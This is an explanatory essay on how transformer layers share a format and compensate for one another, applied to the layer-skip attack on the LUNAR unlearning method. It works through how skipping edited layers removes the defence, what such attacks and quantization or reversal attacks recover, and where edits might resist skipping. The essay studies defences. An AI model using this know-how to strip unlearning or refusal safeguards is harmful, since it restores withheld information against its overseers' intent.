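If each layer expected input in its own format, even a small change could confuse a later layer. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged layers to test whether they share a format. They compare the middle layers to painters passing a canvas down a line. Each painter adds a few strokes or leaves the canvas alone, and can work on a canvas from anyone earlier in the line.

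Most of their experiments used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, without retraining it. They kept the first and last few layers in place and changed what happened to the ones between. They then scored the model on five tests, including science questions, word prediction and GSM8K arithmetic. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful, judged by the median over the tests.

| Change to the middle layers | Result |
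|---|---|
| Random order, or all at once on the same input with the averaged output fed back in | Least damage |
| Reverse order | Gradual decline |
| All at once on the same input, outputs averaged, one pass only | Gradual decline, except on GSM8K |
| Skip them | Gradual decline, worse than any rearrangement above |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Rapid fall to guessing |

Running the layers in the wrong order worked better than leaving them out. A layer can therefore contribute something useful even when its input comes from the wrong layer, which would be hard to explain if each layer used its own format for inputs and outputs. Lad and colleagues also found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

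Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did far more damage than skipping them, which would not have happened if they all did the same job. The layers share a format but do different things with it, so skipping one does lose something. The shared format explains why the next layer can still use its input, but not why the lost contribution is so often unimportant. Arithmetic again suffered more, with scores on GSM8K and on ARC, the science test, falling fastest in most of the experiments. Sun, Pickett and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning depends more on the order of the steps.

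They also measured the cosine similarity between the stream after different layers. In Llama 2 13B, with 40 layers counted from 0, the layers fell into groups: layer 0 alone, layers 1 to 3, the long middle, and the last one or two. This is weaker evidence for a shared middle format than the rearrangement tests, which show that the layers still work when rearranged. If each middle layer's update is small relative to the stream, the stream will look similar from one layer to the next whether or not the layers have anything else in common.

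Lad and colleagues propose a division of labour that would account for these groups. They describe four stages:

1. Detokenization. The earliest layers combine word fragments and neighbouring tokens into whole words and names.
2. Feature engineering. Layers up to about the middle build up information about the text, with little visible progress towards the next word.
3. Prediction ensembling. From about halfway, many neurons each raise the probability of particular words, and their contributions add up like votes.
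4. Residual sharpening. The final layers mostly lower the probability of words that no longer fit.

Deleting a layer from the third stage removes some members of the ensemble but leaves the rest. This version of the ensemble idea is narrower and more plausible than one that treats every path as a member. Part of the evidence for the stages is that tokens' attention to the five tokens before them falls with depth, and that the number of neurons promoting particular words rises after the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues object that the attention measure is ambiguous, because a layer that attends less to the last five tokens may only be drawing on text further back.

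Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can be under way at once. They also warn that the stages describe averages, and that particular kinds of token may go through their own sequence of steps, as in factual recall. The stages are therefore a poor basis for guessing which layer holds a given forgotten fact.

### Later layers that compensate

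Later layers also adjust when an earlier one is removed. When one layer of attention heads stops contributing to an answer, later layers can contribute more, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention sublayer with that sublayer's outputs for other prompts, then looked at the logit (the score before softmax) of the word the intact model preferred.

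A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the component is removed and all later layers have responded. In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, after they disabled the attention sublayer in layer 18, the attention sublayer in layer 20 raised its own contribution. Late MLPs normally lower the preferred word's logit, but they lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. These responses were strongest when the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, and there they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

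In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

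Some of the repair isn't a response by later layers at all. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial share, perhaps 30 per cent, to the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If the removed output pointed roughly along the stream, the stream gets shorter, the new factor $S'$ is smaller, and every remaining contribution counts for more. The change in the logit when the only thing that reacts is the normalisation is

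$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head whose removal takes away 0.5, and a stream that becomes about 2 per cent shorter, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. This matters for skipping in particular, because skipping sets a layer's output to zero. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head can shorten the stream more than replacing its output with one from another text, and can even raise the score of the correct word.

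These experiments are only partial evidence about skipped layers, because they disable a layer's attention but leave its MLP in place, while a layer skip removes both. Self-repair can also do little for the last few layers, since few layers come after them. McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a model would have this ability, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. Their model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious cause. They conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would reward the model for having backups.

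In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for a simpler possibility, that layers adjust to each other all the time. They compared the updates that neighbouring layers make during ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, and the effect was clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

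Suppose that layers 10 and 11 each add a vector of length 5, and that the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2. Layer 11 then cancels 5 × 0.2 = 1 of the 5 units that layer 10 added along its own direction. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's update and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. So if layer 10 is removed, most of the correction should disappear too, and the stream loses about 4 units in that direction instead of 5. The reduction is modest, but it shows how a model could adapt to a missing layer without having learned anything about missing layers.

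The correction develops during training. In the open model OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. It can't be the same as self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but not the correction. It is strongest on numbers, dates and punctuation. If neighbouring layers depend on each other more closely for these tokens, skipping a layer might affect an answer that consists of a date more than ordinary prose, though nobody seems to have checked.

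Self-repair probably doesn't protect a defence added to one layer after training. The other layers keep their old weights, which learned to compensate for what the layer originally did but were never trained to restore the new behaviour. If anything, self-repair should help an attacker, because it limits the general damage that skipping the layer causes. This is an inference, because the self-repair experiments used unedited models.

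### Which explanation predicts the first-layer exception?

Removing the first layer ruins nearly every model, and the idea of a common middle format explains this best. If the layers from the second or third onwards are adapted to a stream that already represents words in context, a bare embedding, which carries no context, is the wrong input for them. This fits Lad and colleagues' view that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, especially in the Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel. The first MLP in those models therefore receives just the current token, so it can only enrich that token's embedding.

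Lad and colleagues inferred the special role of the first layer partly from the damage its removal causes, so that damage can't also count as independent support. Busigin and Pinter (2026) provide better evidence in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They swapped internal activations between pairs of matched inputs to Llama 2 7B and traced where the model joins fragments into English words. They located the process in Layer 1, which is the first or second layer depending on whether the count starts at 1 or 0. Attention there passes information from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment's embedding. They could predict well whether the joining had succeeded from early-layer activations alone. Without this step, the remaining layers have to process text in which many words are still split into fragments.

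Small updates only partly explain why the first layer is an exception. In the toy model above, layer 1 has the highest block influence, at 0.293, because the residual stream vector is still short. Layer 2 follows at 0.184, so the damage from removing a layer should tail off over several layers. In Pythia 6.9B, however, the first layer was crucial, while removing the second did little damage. Self-repair alone wrongly predicts that the first layer's removal should be the easiest to repair, since it has the most layers after it. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling attention in early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Early layers matter because later layers build on their output and can't easily replace it.

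None of the four explanations predicts the other critical layers well inside the stack, such as layers 14 to 20 of Llama-3.1-70B. Finding them still requires removing each layer in turn and testing the model.

### What the second half of the model does

Csordás and colleagues tested directly how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, once normally and once with a single layer skipped. For each later layer $l$ they then computed how much its update had changed,

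$$\frac{\|g_l(x_l) - g_l(\bar{x}_l)\|}{\|g_l(x_l)\|}$$

where $\bar{x}_l$ is the stream that reaches layer $l$ after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer does exactly what it did before, and a value of 1 means that its update has changed by as much as its own length.

Skipping a layer changed many later updates considerably when the layer was in the first half of the model, but changed them little when it was in the second half. The updates in the second half are therefore fairly close to independent, and Gromov and colleagues noted that losing one update would matter little if the updates were independent.

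The late layers still matter for the model's next word, since skipping them changed its output probabilities about as much as skipping early ones. But when Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the first part of a text, layers in the second half of the model made almost no difference to the rest of the text, apart from a few at the very top. Late layers seem to refine the current prediction and pass on little that later tokens use, which may be why removing them harms written arithmetic much more than multiple-choice answers.

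The study used the largest change over all tokens and prompts, not the average, because some late layers may be needed only occasionally. The maximum is good for finding rare dependence but less useful for judging typical damage. The results also rest on only ten problems from a single test, although other Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, though they had expected this because a model has to finish one step before it can build on the result. The layers that influenced later tokens were about the same for easy and hard problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and for questions that needed fewer or more reasoning steps. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much smaller 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched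 best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more and smaller steps. If so, any one layer should matter less in a deeper model, and Lad and colleagues did find deeper models more robust to layer deletion.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the loss of whole models. It finds that the depth-related part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers, probably because many similar layers average out each other's errors. By that relation, a model trained with 31 layers would have a depth-related loss about 3 per cent higher than one trained with 32. Skipping a layer in a trained 32-layer model should raise the loss by more than this, because the other 31 layers were not trained to work without it.

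*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It persisted in versions trained to follow instructions and in those trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. So training a model to reason doesn't by itself make its layers harder to skip. Models that gain their layers gradually during training use more of their depth, and if developers adopt that method, removing a layer may do more damage in future models.

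## What is the layer-skip attack, and how did the first defence tested against it hold up?

A layer-skip attack runs a model without the layers that a defence edited, to recover what the defence suppressed. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, describe the attack and try it on LUNAR, their own unlearning method. The attack recovered almost nothing. But skipping every layer that LUNAR changed also removes LUNAR, so the models probably failed to answer because they had lost layers they needed.

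### How LUNAR makes a model decline to answer

Many unlearning methods only push a model away from the right answers, and its new answers can be odd. Shen and colleagues asked versions of Llama 2 7B, unlearned by different methods, for the date of a contract between two invented companies. Three made up another date, one still gave the correct date, and one produced a string of digits and punctuation. The LUNAR version replied that it could not determine the date, which is close to what Llama 2 7B normally says about a contract it has never seen.

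LUNAR gets this reply by reusing the model's existing ability to decline. Chat models refuse some requests, and many also reply that they have no information when asked about a made-up country. LUNAR moves the residual stream for forget-set prompts to where it would be for prompts that get these responses. The later layers, which LUNAR does not change, then produce a refusal. The method therefore requires a model that can already decline, which Shen and colleagues list as a limitation.

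The first step is to work out the direction of the move. LUNAR uses two sets of prompts, the forget set $D_f$ and a reference set $D_{\text{ref}}$ of prompts that the model already declines. Write $a_l(p)$ for the stream just after layer $l$ on prompt $p$. The unlearning vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{ref}}} a_l(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{p \in D_f} a_l(p)$$

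Suppose the stream held only two numbers. If the forget prompts average (2, 1) and the reference prompts average (0, 4), the unlearning vector is (−2, 3), and a forget prompt at (2.5, 0.5) should move to (0.5, 3.5). Adding the vector moves the forget set's average exactly onto the reference set's average, but each prompt keeps its own offset from that average. LUNAR's target therefore preserves the differences between the forgotten prompts.

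Earlier researchers had computed vectors like this from two opposite sets, such as harmful and harmless requests. Shen and colleagues found that the two sets need not be related. For their reference set they used either harmful requests or 200 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Harmful requests worked better when the model had learned the facts during fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, both sets worked equally well.

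### Choosing the layer and training it

Shen and colleagues next choose the layer where LUNAR makes the move. For each candidate layer, they collect the model's redirected replies to the forget set and turn each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. They then compute two average cosine similarities. $s_1$ compares the replies with a list of desired ones, such as an apology for not having access to the information. $s_2$ compares them with refusals that give the wrong reason, such as that the question is dangerous or unethical. They choose the layer with the highest $s_1 - s_2$.

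The second score matters because the reference set may consist of harmful requests, and a model redirected towards them could start replying that contract dates are harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, one layer scores 0.70 on $s_1$ and 0.50 on $s_2$, and another scores 0.65 and 0.20. The first layer's replies are slightly closer to the desired wording, but the second layer has the higher $s_1 - s_2$, 0.45 against 0.20, because its replies seldom give the wrong reason. Shen and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the probability that a reply begins with "I", and found that maximising it could produce replies made of many "I"s in a row.

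For Llama 2 7B they chose layer 19 of 32. The choice depends only on the quality of the refusals. Neither score measures how much the model depends on the layer, so the highest-scoring layer could still be easy to skip.

The last step is to train the chosen layer to make the move by itself. The target for each prompt depends on which set the prompt belongs to:

$$a'_l(p) = \begin{cases} a_l(p) + r_l & \text{if } p \text{ is in the forget set} \\ a_l(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is in the retain set} \end{cases}$$

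The loss is the average squared distance between this target and the layer's output during training. The forget-set part moves the layer's outputs for forgotten prompts towards the refusal region, and the retain-set part keeps its outputs for other prompts from changing. Shen and colleagues train on the whole forget set and an equal number of randomly chosen retain examples, which is 40 questions in total when the forget set is one PISTOL contract.

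Training changes only the down-projection. The layer adds the MLP's output to the stream, so moving that output by $r_l$ moves the stream by $r_l$. No nonlinear function follows the down-projection within the MLP, so training is an ordinary linear regression problem with an exact solution. Shen and colleagues use gradient descent instead, because the exact solution requires inverting a very large matrix.

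The regression also reveals what kind of change LUNAR makes. Let $h$ be the input to the down-projection $W$ for one token. At the start of training, the output is already right for retain-set tokens and is off by exactly $r_l$ for forget-set tokens. Every error points along $r_l$, so every correction that plain gradient descent makes does too. The edited layer therefore computes

$$hW + (h \cdot u)\, r_l$$

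where $u$ is a vector that training adjusts until $h \cdot u$ is close to 1 for forget-set tokens and close to 0 for the rest. Shen and colleagues don't write the edit this way, but it follows from their loss. The edit is a detector attached to a push. The original term $hW$ is still there in full, and the edit erases nothing that the layer or any other layer has stored.

The detector's task is harder than the formula suggests. A question about a forgotten contract can begin with the same words as one about a retained contract. Because the model reads from left to right, the two prompts have identical streams until the first company's name appears, but the training target is a push in one case and none in the other. Some companies also have several contracts, only one of which the model should forget, so the detector has to respond to the pair of names. Training can't satisfy all these requirements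 exactly, so some error always remains.

LUNAR nevertheless works well when nobody attacks it. On PISTOL, the edited Llama 2 7B scored 0.007 on the forget set and 0.922 on the retain set, measured by ROUGE-1 recall. Shen and colleagues combine the two into a deviation score, where lower is better:

$$DS = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1 - R)^2}$$

Here $F$ is the forget-set score and $R$ the retain-set score. LUNAR scored 7.8, and the best of the other unlearning methods tested on this model scored 22.8.

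They also trained a comparison model only on the retained contracts, the textbook ideal of unlearning. It scored 34.1, more than four times worse than LUNAR. It recalled the retained contracts perfectly, but also scored 0.341 on a contract it had never seen. Presumably it had learned the usual form of answers about contracts and guessed from that, and some guesses were right or shared words with the right answer. So a fluent model that always answers would score about a third on the forget set even if it knew nothing about it.

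### The attack, and the defence of editing several layers

Shen and colleagues define the layer-skip attack as bypassing the layer or layers that LUNAR edited. They expect it can work because transformers behave like ensembles, citing the path counts of Veit and colleagues and the jet expansions of Chen, Xu and colleagues. Their definition doesn't specify whether the attacker drops the whole layer or only its MLP, but either removes the edit.

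Their countermeasure is to edit more than one layer. They rank the layers by $s_1 - s_2$ and edit the best $K$, so an attacker has to skip $K$ layers to remove the whole defence. For Llama 2 7B, $K$ was 3. They recommend editing a single layer when the company running the model keeps the weights private, and several when skipping is a realistic threat.

Editing more layers did little harm in ordinary use. In the comparison published with the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the retain-set score on PISTOL went from 0.922 to 0.920 for Llama 2 7B and stayed at 1.000 for Gemma 7B. Qwen2-7B's score fell more, from 0.943 to 0.900. The forget-set scores hardly changed.

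### What skipping can recover

The residual equation largely determines what an attacker can achieve. The following argument requires very little beyond Shen and colleagues' description of the attack, though they don't make it themselves.

Let $S$ be the set of layers whose weights the defence changed. The embedding, the output step and all other layers are as they were. Now run the original model and the edited model on the same prompt, and skip every layer in $S$ in both. At a skipped layer, neither model uses the layer's weights. At every other layer, both models use the same weights. So if the two streams are equal when they enter a layer, they are equal when they leave it. They start out equal, because the embeddings are the same, and so they stay equal to the end. Writing $M_{\setminus S}$ for a model run without the layers in $S$,

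$$M^{\text{edited}}_{\setminus S} = M^{\text{original}}_{\setminus S}$$

With all its edited layers removed, the defended model gives the same next-token probabilities on every prompt as the original model without those layers, so the defence no longer has any effect. The same holds for removing only the edited MLPs, compared with the original model without those MLPs. The match fails if the attacker misses an edited layer, because that layer keeps redirecting.

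An edit confined to $S$ therefore gives no protection of its own once the attacker skips all of $S$. Any remaining resistance comes from how much the original model depends on those layers. Whether the same three layers were edited by LUNAR, edited by a different unlearning method or filled with random numbers, the model would score exactly the same after the attack. The defender still controls which layers the attacker has to give up, and that can be a useful defence if the model depends heavily on them.

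The table below uses invented numbers to show three possible outcomes. In each case, the original model scores 0.95 on the forget set and the edited model scores 0.01 before the attack. The last two columns apply to both models, because they are identical once the layers are skipped.

| Invented case | Forget set, layers skipped | Retain set, layers skipped |
|---|---|---|
| The model can easily spare the layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |
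| The model needs the layers for all its answers | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| The layers hold the forgotten facts and little else | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The attack succeeds in the first case and leaves the attacker with a broken model in the second. In the third, the best outcome for the defender, the attacker gets a working model that no longer contains the forgotten facts. This third case is also the least likely for LUNAR, because the method doesn't move facts into the layers it edits, and there is no obvious reason for a model to store one contract in different layers from nineteen others of the same kind. The forget-set score alone isn't enough to distinguish the second case from the third.

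### What happened when they skipped the edited layers

The first version of the paper reported the attack on three models. The October 2025 version, published at NeurIPS, repeats those figures and adds results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All scores are ROUGE-1 on the PISTOL forget set, with LUNAR applied to several layers.

| Model | Before skipping | After skipping | Reported since |
|---|---|---|---|
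| Llama 2 7B | 0.007 | 0.117 | First version |
| Gemma 7B | 0.060 | 0.150 | First version |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.012 | 0.115 | First version |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.070 | 0.180 | Second version |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.183 | 0.100 | Second version |

Shen and colleagues call the rise marginal, and in absolute terms it is. If the forget set is one contract with 20 questions, a score of 0.117 corresponds to about 2.3 correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, skipping a layer gave the attacker a lower score than asking the edited model directly.

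Even these scores overstate what came back, because stray word matches and lucky guesses account for some of the points. Shen and colleagues published the answers of Llama 2 7B after the attack, and six of the twenty give a fair impression:

| Asked about the contract | Correct answer | Answer after skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 06-02-1998 | 26-06-1997 |
| Quantity of goods | 8 | 15 |
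| Type of goods | T-shirts | x |
| Interest rate for late payment | 2% | 22222222% |
| Who pays for shipment | Customer | Customer |
| Governing law | State of New York | 1982 |

Only the answer about the cost of shipment is right, and the seller was the one other plausible answer. The date might earn a third of a point if the scorer splits dates at the hyphens, because the model's date and the correct date both contain "06". Gemma 7B did no better. Its one correct answer among those printed was a cooling-off period of 10 days, and several of its other answers turned into repeated syllables.

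Before the attack, Llama 2 7B would have apologised and said that it didn't have the information. Afterwards, none of its twenty answers was a refusal, but nearly all were wrong. This is what one would expect if skipping had both removed the redirection completely and damaged the model. A model that had lost only its knowledge of this contract should still be able to write a plausible interest rate.

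The comparison with the retrained models also shows that low scores after skipping are poor evidence of forgetting. The retrained models had never seen the forgotten contract, and they scored 0.341 (Llama 2 7B), 0.261 (Gemma 7B) and 0.330 (Qwen2-7B) on it by guessing. After the layer-skip attack, the defended versions of the same three models scored 0.117, 0.150 and 0.115. A model that had forgotten the contract but could still guess like the retrained ones would have scored roughly two or three times as high.

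They are, however, decent evidence of how much skipping layers hurts. If the experimenters skipped every layer they had edited, the edited and original models were identical without those layers, so 0.117 is also the score of the original Llama 2 7B with those three layers removed. The intact original presumably scored close to 1, since the retrained model scored 1.000 on the contracts it had learned. If so, removing three of its 32 layers destroyed nearly all of the model's recall of the contract.

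This is a much larger loss than most of the pruning results would suggest. The same model lost little on MMLU when Men and colleagues removed over a quarter of its layers. This may be partly because they removed the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, whereas LUNAR picks layers by the quality of the refusals they produce. It may also be that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are more fragile than general knowledge, or that a damaged model can still pick the right option out of four more easily than it can recall an exact number. Answer length can't fully explain the loss, because the model also got the quantity wrong, which is a single digit.

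An attacker therefore can't count on getting a contract date just because the answer is short. On this evidence, the date is lost along with almost everything else about the contract, at least when the attacker has to skip three layers chosen in this way.

### Three comparisons that would settle it

Shen and colleagues conclude that editing several layers is an effective and robust defence against skipping. That's fair in a narrow sense, because an attacker who repeated their attack exactly would get nothing useful. But they don't report the comparisons needed to show why the attack failed.

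The most obvious comparison is the original model with the same layers skipped. In theory this needs no new experiment, because its score has to equal the one reported for the edited model. It would still be worth running to check the code. If the two scores differed, the attack must have left part of the edit in place, and the published figures would overstate the damage from skipping or understate what an attacker could recover. Printing the scores together would also show readers that LUNAR contributes nothing to the score after the attack.

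They also leave out the retain-set score after skipping, which is the more informative figure because it separates the second and third cases in the invented table. If the attacked Llama 2 7B still answered questions about the other contracts, its low forget-set score would mean that the three layers had held something specific to the forgotten contract. If it failed on those too, the attack had broken the model. The garbled answers make a broken model far more likely. A score on ordinary text would also help, because a model can lose its fine-tuned facts and still write fluently.

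The third missing result is how a one-layer edit performs under the same attack. Shen and colleagues present the one-layer version of LUNAR as their main design, and they say in the abstract that using a single down-projection improves robustness. However, they ran the skipping test on the multi-layer version. They advise editing more layers when skipping is a risk, which suggests that they expect a one-layer edit to be weaker, but they don't report how much weaker.

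As a crude estimate, skipping one layer would leave Llama 2 7B with roughly half of the forgotten answers. This assumes that each of the three skipped layers multiplied the score by the same factor, which would be the cube root of 0.117, or about 0.49. But one of the three layers might account for most of the damage, or the model might work with any one layer missing and fail only when several are skipped together. Removing a single layer usually does little harm on ordinary text, which suggests that the true figure could be well above half, but these particular facts are fragile, which makes this uncertain.

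Knowing how the result changes with $K$ would also help. If recall falls gradually as the attacker skips one, two and three layers, each additional edited layer gives the defender some protection. Editing three layers is unnecessary if recall collapses as soon as the attacker skips one. Shen and colleagues state $K$ only for Llama 2 7B, so we can't tell whether the differences between the five models come from the models or from the number of layers skipped.

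### Other attempts to undo LUNAR

LUNAR concentrates its edit in a few matrices, which makes the edit easy to locate and skip but helps against another threat. Many unlearning methods make tiny changes to weights throughout the model. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, can round those changes away and bring back the forgotten answers. LUNAR makes large changes to very few weights, and these should survive rounding better.

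Shen and colleagues tested this by rounding the weights to 4 bits. The forget-set score of Llama 2 7B rose from 0.007 to 0.167, a larger rise than after skipping. Llama 3 8B rose from 0.070 to 0.123, Gemma 7B stayed at 0.060, and both Qwen models fell to zero. The edited layers were still in place in this test, so the resistance does come from the edit. The claim that a concentrated edit is more robust therefore has some support for rounding, but not for skipping.

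They also tried to reverse the redirection directly, assuming the attacker knows both the layer and the unlearning vector. The score was zero for four of the five models and 0.160 for Qwen2-7B, higher than its score after skipping. They argue that many different streams lead to a refusal, whereas a particular fact depends on a very precise one, so a slightly inaccurate reversal produces a wrong answer. Rewording the questions also had little success, with scores of 0.019 to 0.036.

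Shen and colleagues also ran a logit lens test, which is less reassuring than it looks. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the stream at an earlier layer, to show which words the model favours at that point. They applied it to Llama 2 7B just before and just after the edited layer, 19, and found only unrelated words and fragments. They took this to mean that the forgotten information could not be recovered at either point.

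But an edit confined to layer 19 can't affect earlier layers. For any prompt, the stream after layer 18 is the same in the edited model as in the original, which answers the question correctly. So whatever the later layers need to produce the answer is either already in that stream or in their own weights, which are also unchanged. The lens would have shown the same unrelated words at layer 18 before the unlearning. It can miss information that a model holds in a form that doesn't yet resemble words.

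Results on related methods support this. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) covers several unlearning techniques that also shift activations, though not LUNAR. The logit lens often failed to reveal the forgotten knowledge in those models, but attacks that changed the weights restored much of it, often bringing accuracy close to its level before unlearning. The knowledge had evidently survived in a form the lens couldn't read.

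The same seems to be true of LUNAR. In a 2026 forum post, a researcher reports using methods other than layer skipping to recover much of the material that LUNAR had made a model forget. The experiments used only Llama 2 7B, synthetic contracts and a one-layer edit, so recovery might be harder with real data or with LUNAR applied to several layers.

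## Does an edit in the early-to-middle layers resist skipping?

Placing an edit in the early-to-middle layers probably isn't enough to make it resist skipping. Skipping one of these layers disturbs more of the later computation than skipping a late layer, and models seem to recall some facts there. But in most models, removing a single layer after the first few usually does little damage. Designers of defences have tested how well an edit works at different depths, but those tests don't measure how much the model's performance drops when an attacker skips the edited layer.

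### The argument for editing early

Every layer works on the sum of what came before it. If a defender edits layer 8 of a 32-layer model, the 24 later layers all depend on that layer to some degree. An attacker who skips layer 8 removes the defence, but also gives those later layers an input unlike any they saw in training. If the model builds the forbidden answer on what layer 8 contributes, the attacker loses the answer too. Only four layers follow layer 28, so skipping a defence there should disrupt the model much less.

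Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' updates more than skipping one in the second half. Chen, Tan and colleagues found that it also reduced MMLU accuracy more. Neither result shows that skipping the layer removes a particular answer. An update can change substantially without changing the most probable next word, and a model that scores lower on a broad exam may still recall a contract date.

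Self-repair counts against the argument that an early-to-middle edit resists skipping. An earlier edit leaves more layers after it that can make up for the skipped one, and McGrath and colleagues saw the strongest compensation when they disabled attention in the middle of the model.

An early edit also leaves more later layers to enlarge its effect. Shen and colleagues measured how far LUNAR moved the residual stream of Llama 2 7B for forget-set prompts. The average distance was zero up to layer 18, 0.010 after the edited layer 19, and 0.052 after layer 32. Some of that growth may reflect the stream's vectors getting longer with depth. The growth also doesn't protect against skipping, because an attacker who skips layer 19 removes the change that the later layers would enlarge.

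Shen and colleagues chose their layers for a different reason. They expected redirection to work best in the middle layers, where interpretability researchers had found the most abstract representations, and their scores for the quality of refusals agreed. Against skipping, they recommend editing more layers, not earlier ones. The best layers they found are mostly past the midpoint:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for LUNAR | Relative depth |
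|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 21 | 75% |

Only the edit in Llama 3 8B could count as early-to-middle, and just barely. The researcher who recovered LUNAR's forgotten contracts in 2026 used an edit at layer 22 of Llama 2 7B, which is even deeper.

The layer-skip scores also show no sign that shallower edits resist skipping better. Llama 3 8B, whose best layer was the shallowest, had the highest forget-set score after skipping, well above that of Qwen2-7B, whose best layer was the deepest. However, five different models are too few to establish a trend, and the attack skipped several layers in each model, not just the one in the table.

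### Where an edit works and where skipping hurts

A defender needs a layer where the edit works and where skipping the layer damages something the attacker needs. What the attacker needs depends on the defence. Someone who wants one forgotten contract date can skip the layer for that question and run the complete model for everything else, so general damage to the model won't deter them unless it also destroys the date. Someone trying to get past a refusal usually wants a long and competent answer, so general damage matters more to them.

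Skipping the first layer does the most damage and ruins nearly every model. But an edit would be hard to make work there, because LUNAR has to distinguish contracts by the pair of company names in the question, and the first layer has barely begun to combine words.

*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how deep a defence may need to be. The researchers tested four 32-layer chat models on harmless requests, openly harmful requests, and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell the three apart from the stream at the last token. Accuracy stayed above 95 per cent from the 10th or 11th layer onward. A defence that acts on every token might work at an earlier layer, because useful information could reach other tokens before the last one. Still, a defence that must recognise its targets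 can't go in the layer where skipping does the most damage if the stream there doesn't yet distinguish those targets from other prompts.

In the middle layers, by contrast, the residual stream contains enough information for a detector, but most of the layers can be skipped with little damage to the model. A defender's best hope is to edit one of the exceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 and 15, both in the first half of the model, were among the six most important layers under ablation. An edit in layer 8 might therefore resist skipping while an edit in layer 10 doesn't.

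The advice to edit the early-to-middle layers is thus too coarse. The critical layers differ between models, so a defender would have to find them in the model they want to protect. They would also have to test recall of the forgotten facts, because a layer that matters for ordinary text may not matter for recalling a contract date.

### Where does the model recall the forgotten fact?

An attacker is most likely to lose an answer by skipping a layer that helps produce it. The best-known method for finding such layers is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first run is normal, and the model's internal states are recorded. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which obscures the subject of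 the prompt. The third run uses the same noise but restores one recorded state, at one layer and one token. If the correct answer becomes more likely again, that state carried information about it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the normal run, 0.05 in the noisy run, and 0.35 after the researchers restore one state. The effect of that state is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

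In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues found a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name. It came mainly from the MLPs and peaked around layer 15, about a third of the way through. They concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject. Shen and colleagues cite this work as a reason for confining LUNAR's edit to an MLP, though they place the edit at a greater relative depth.

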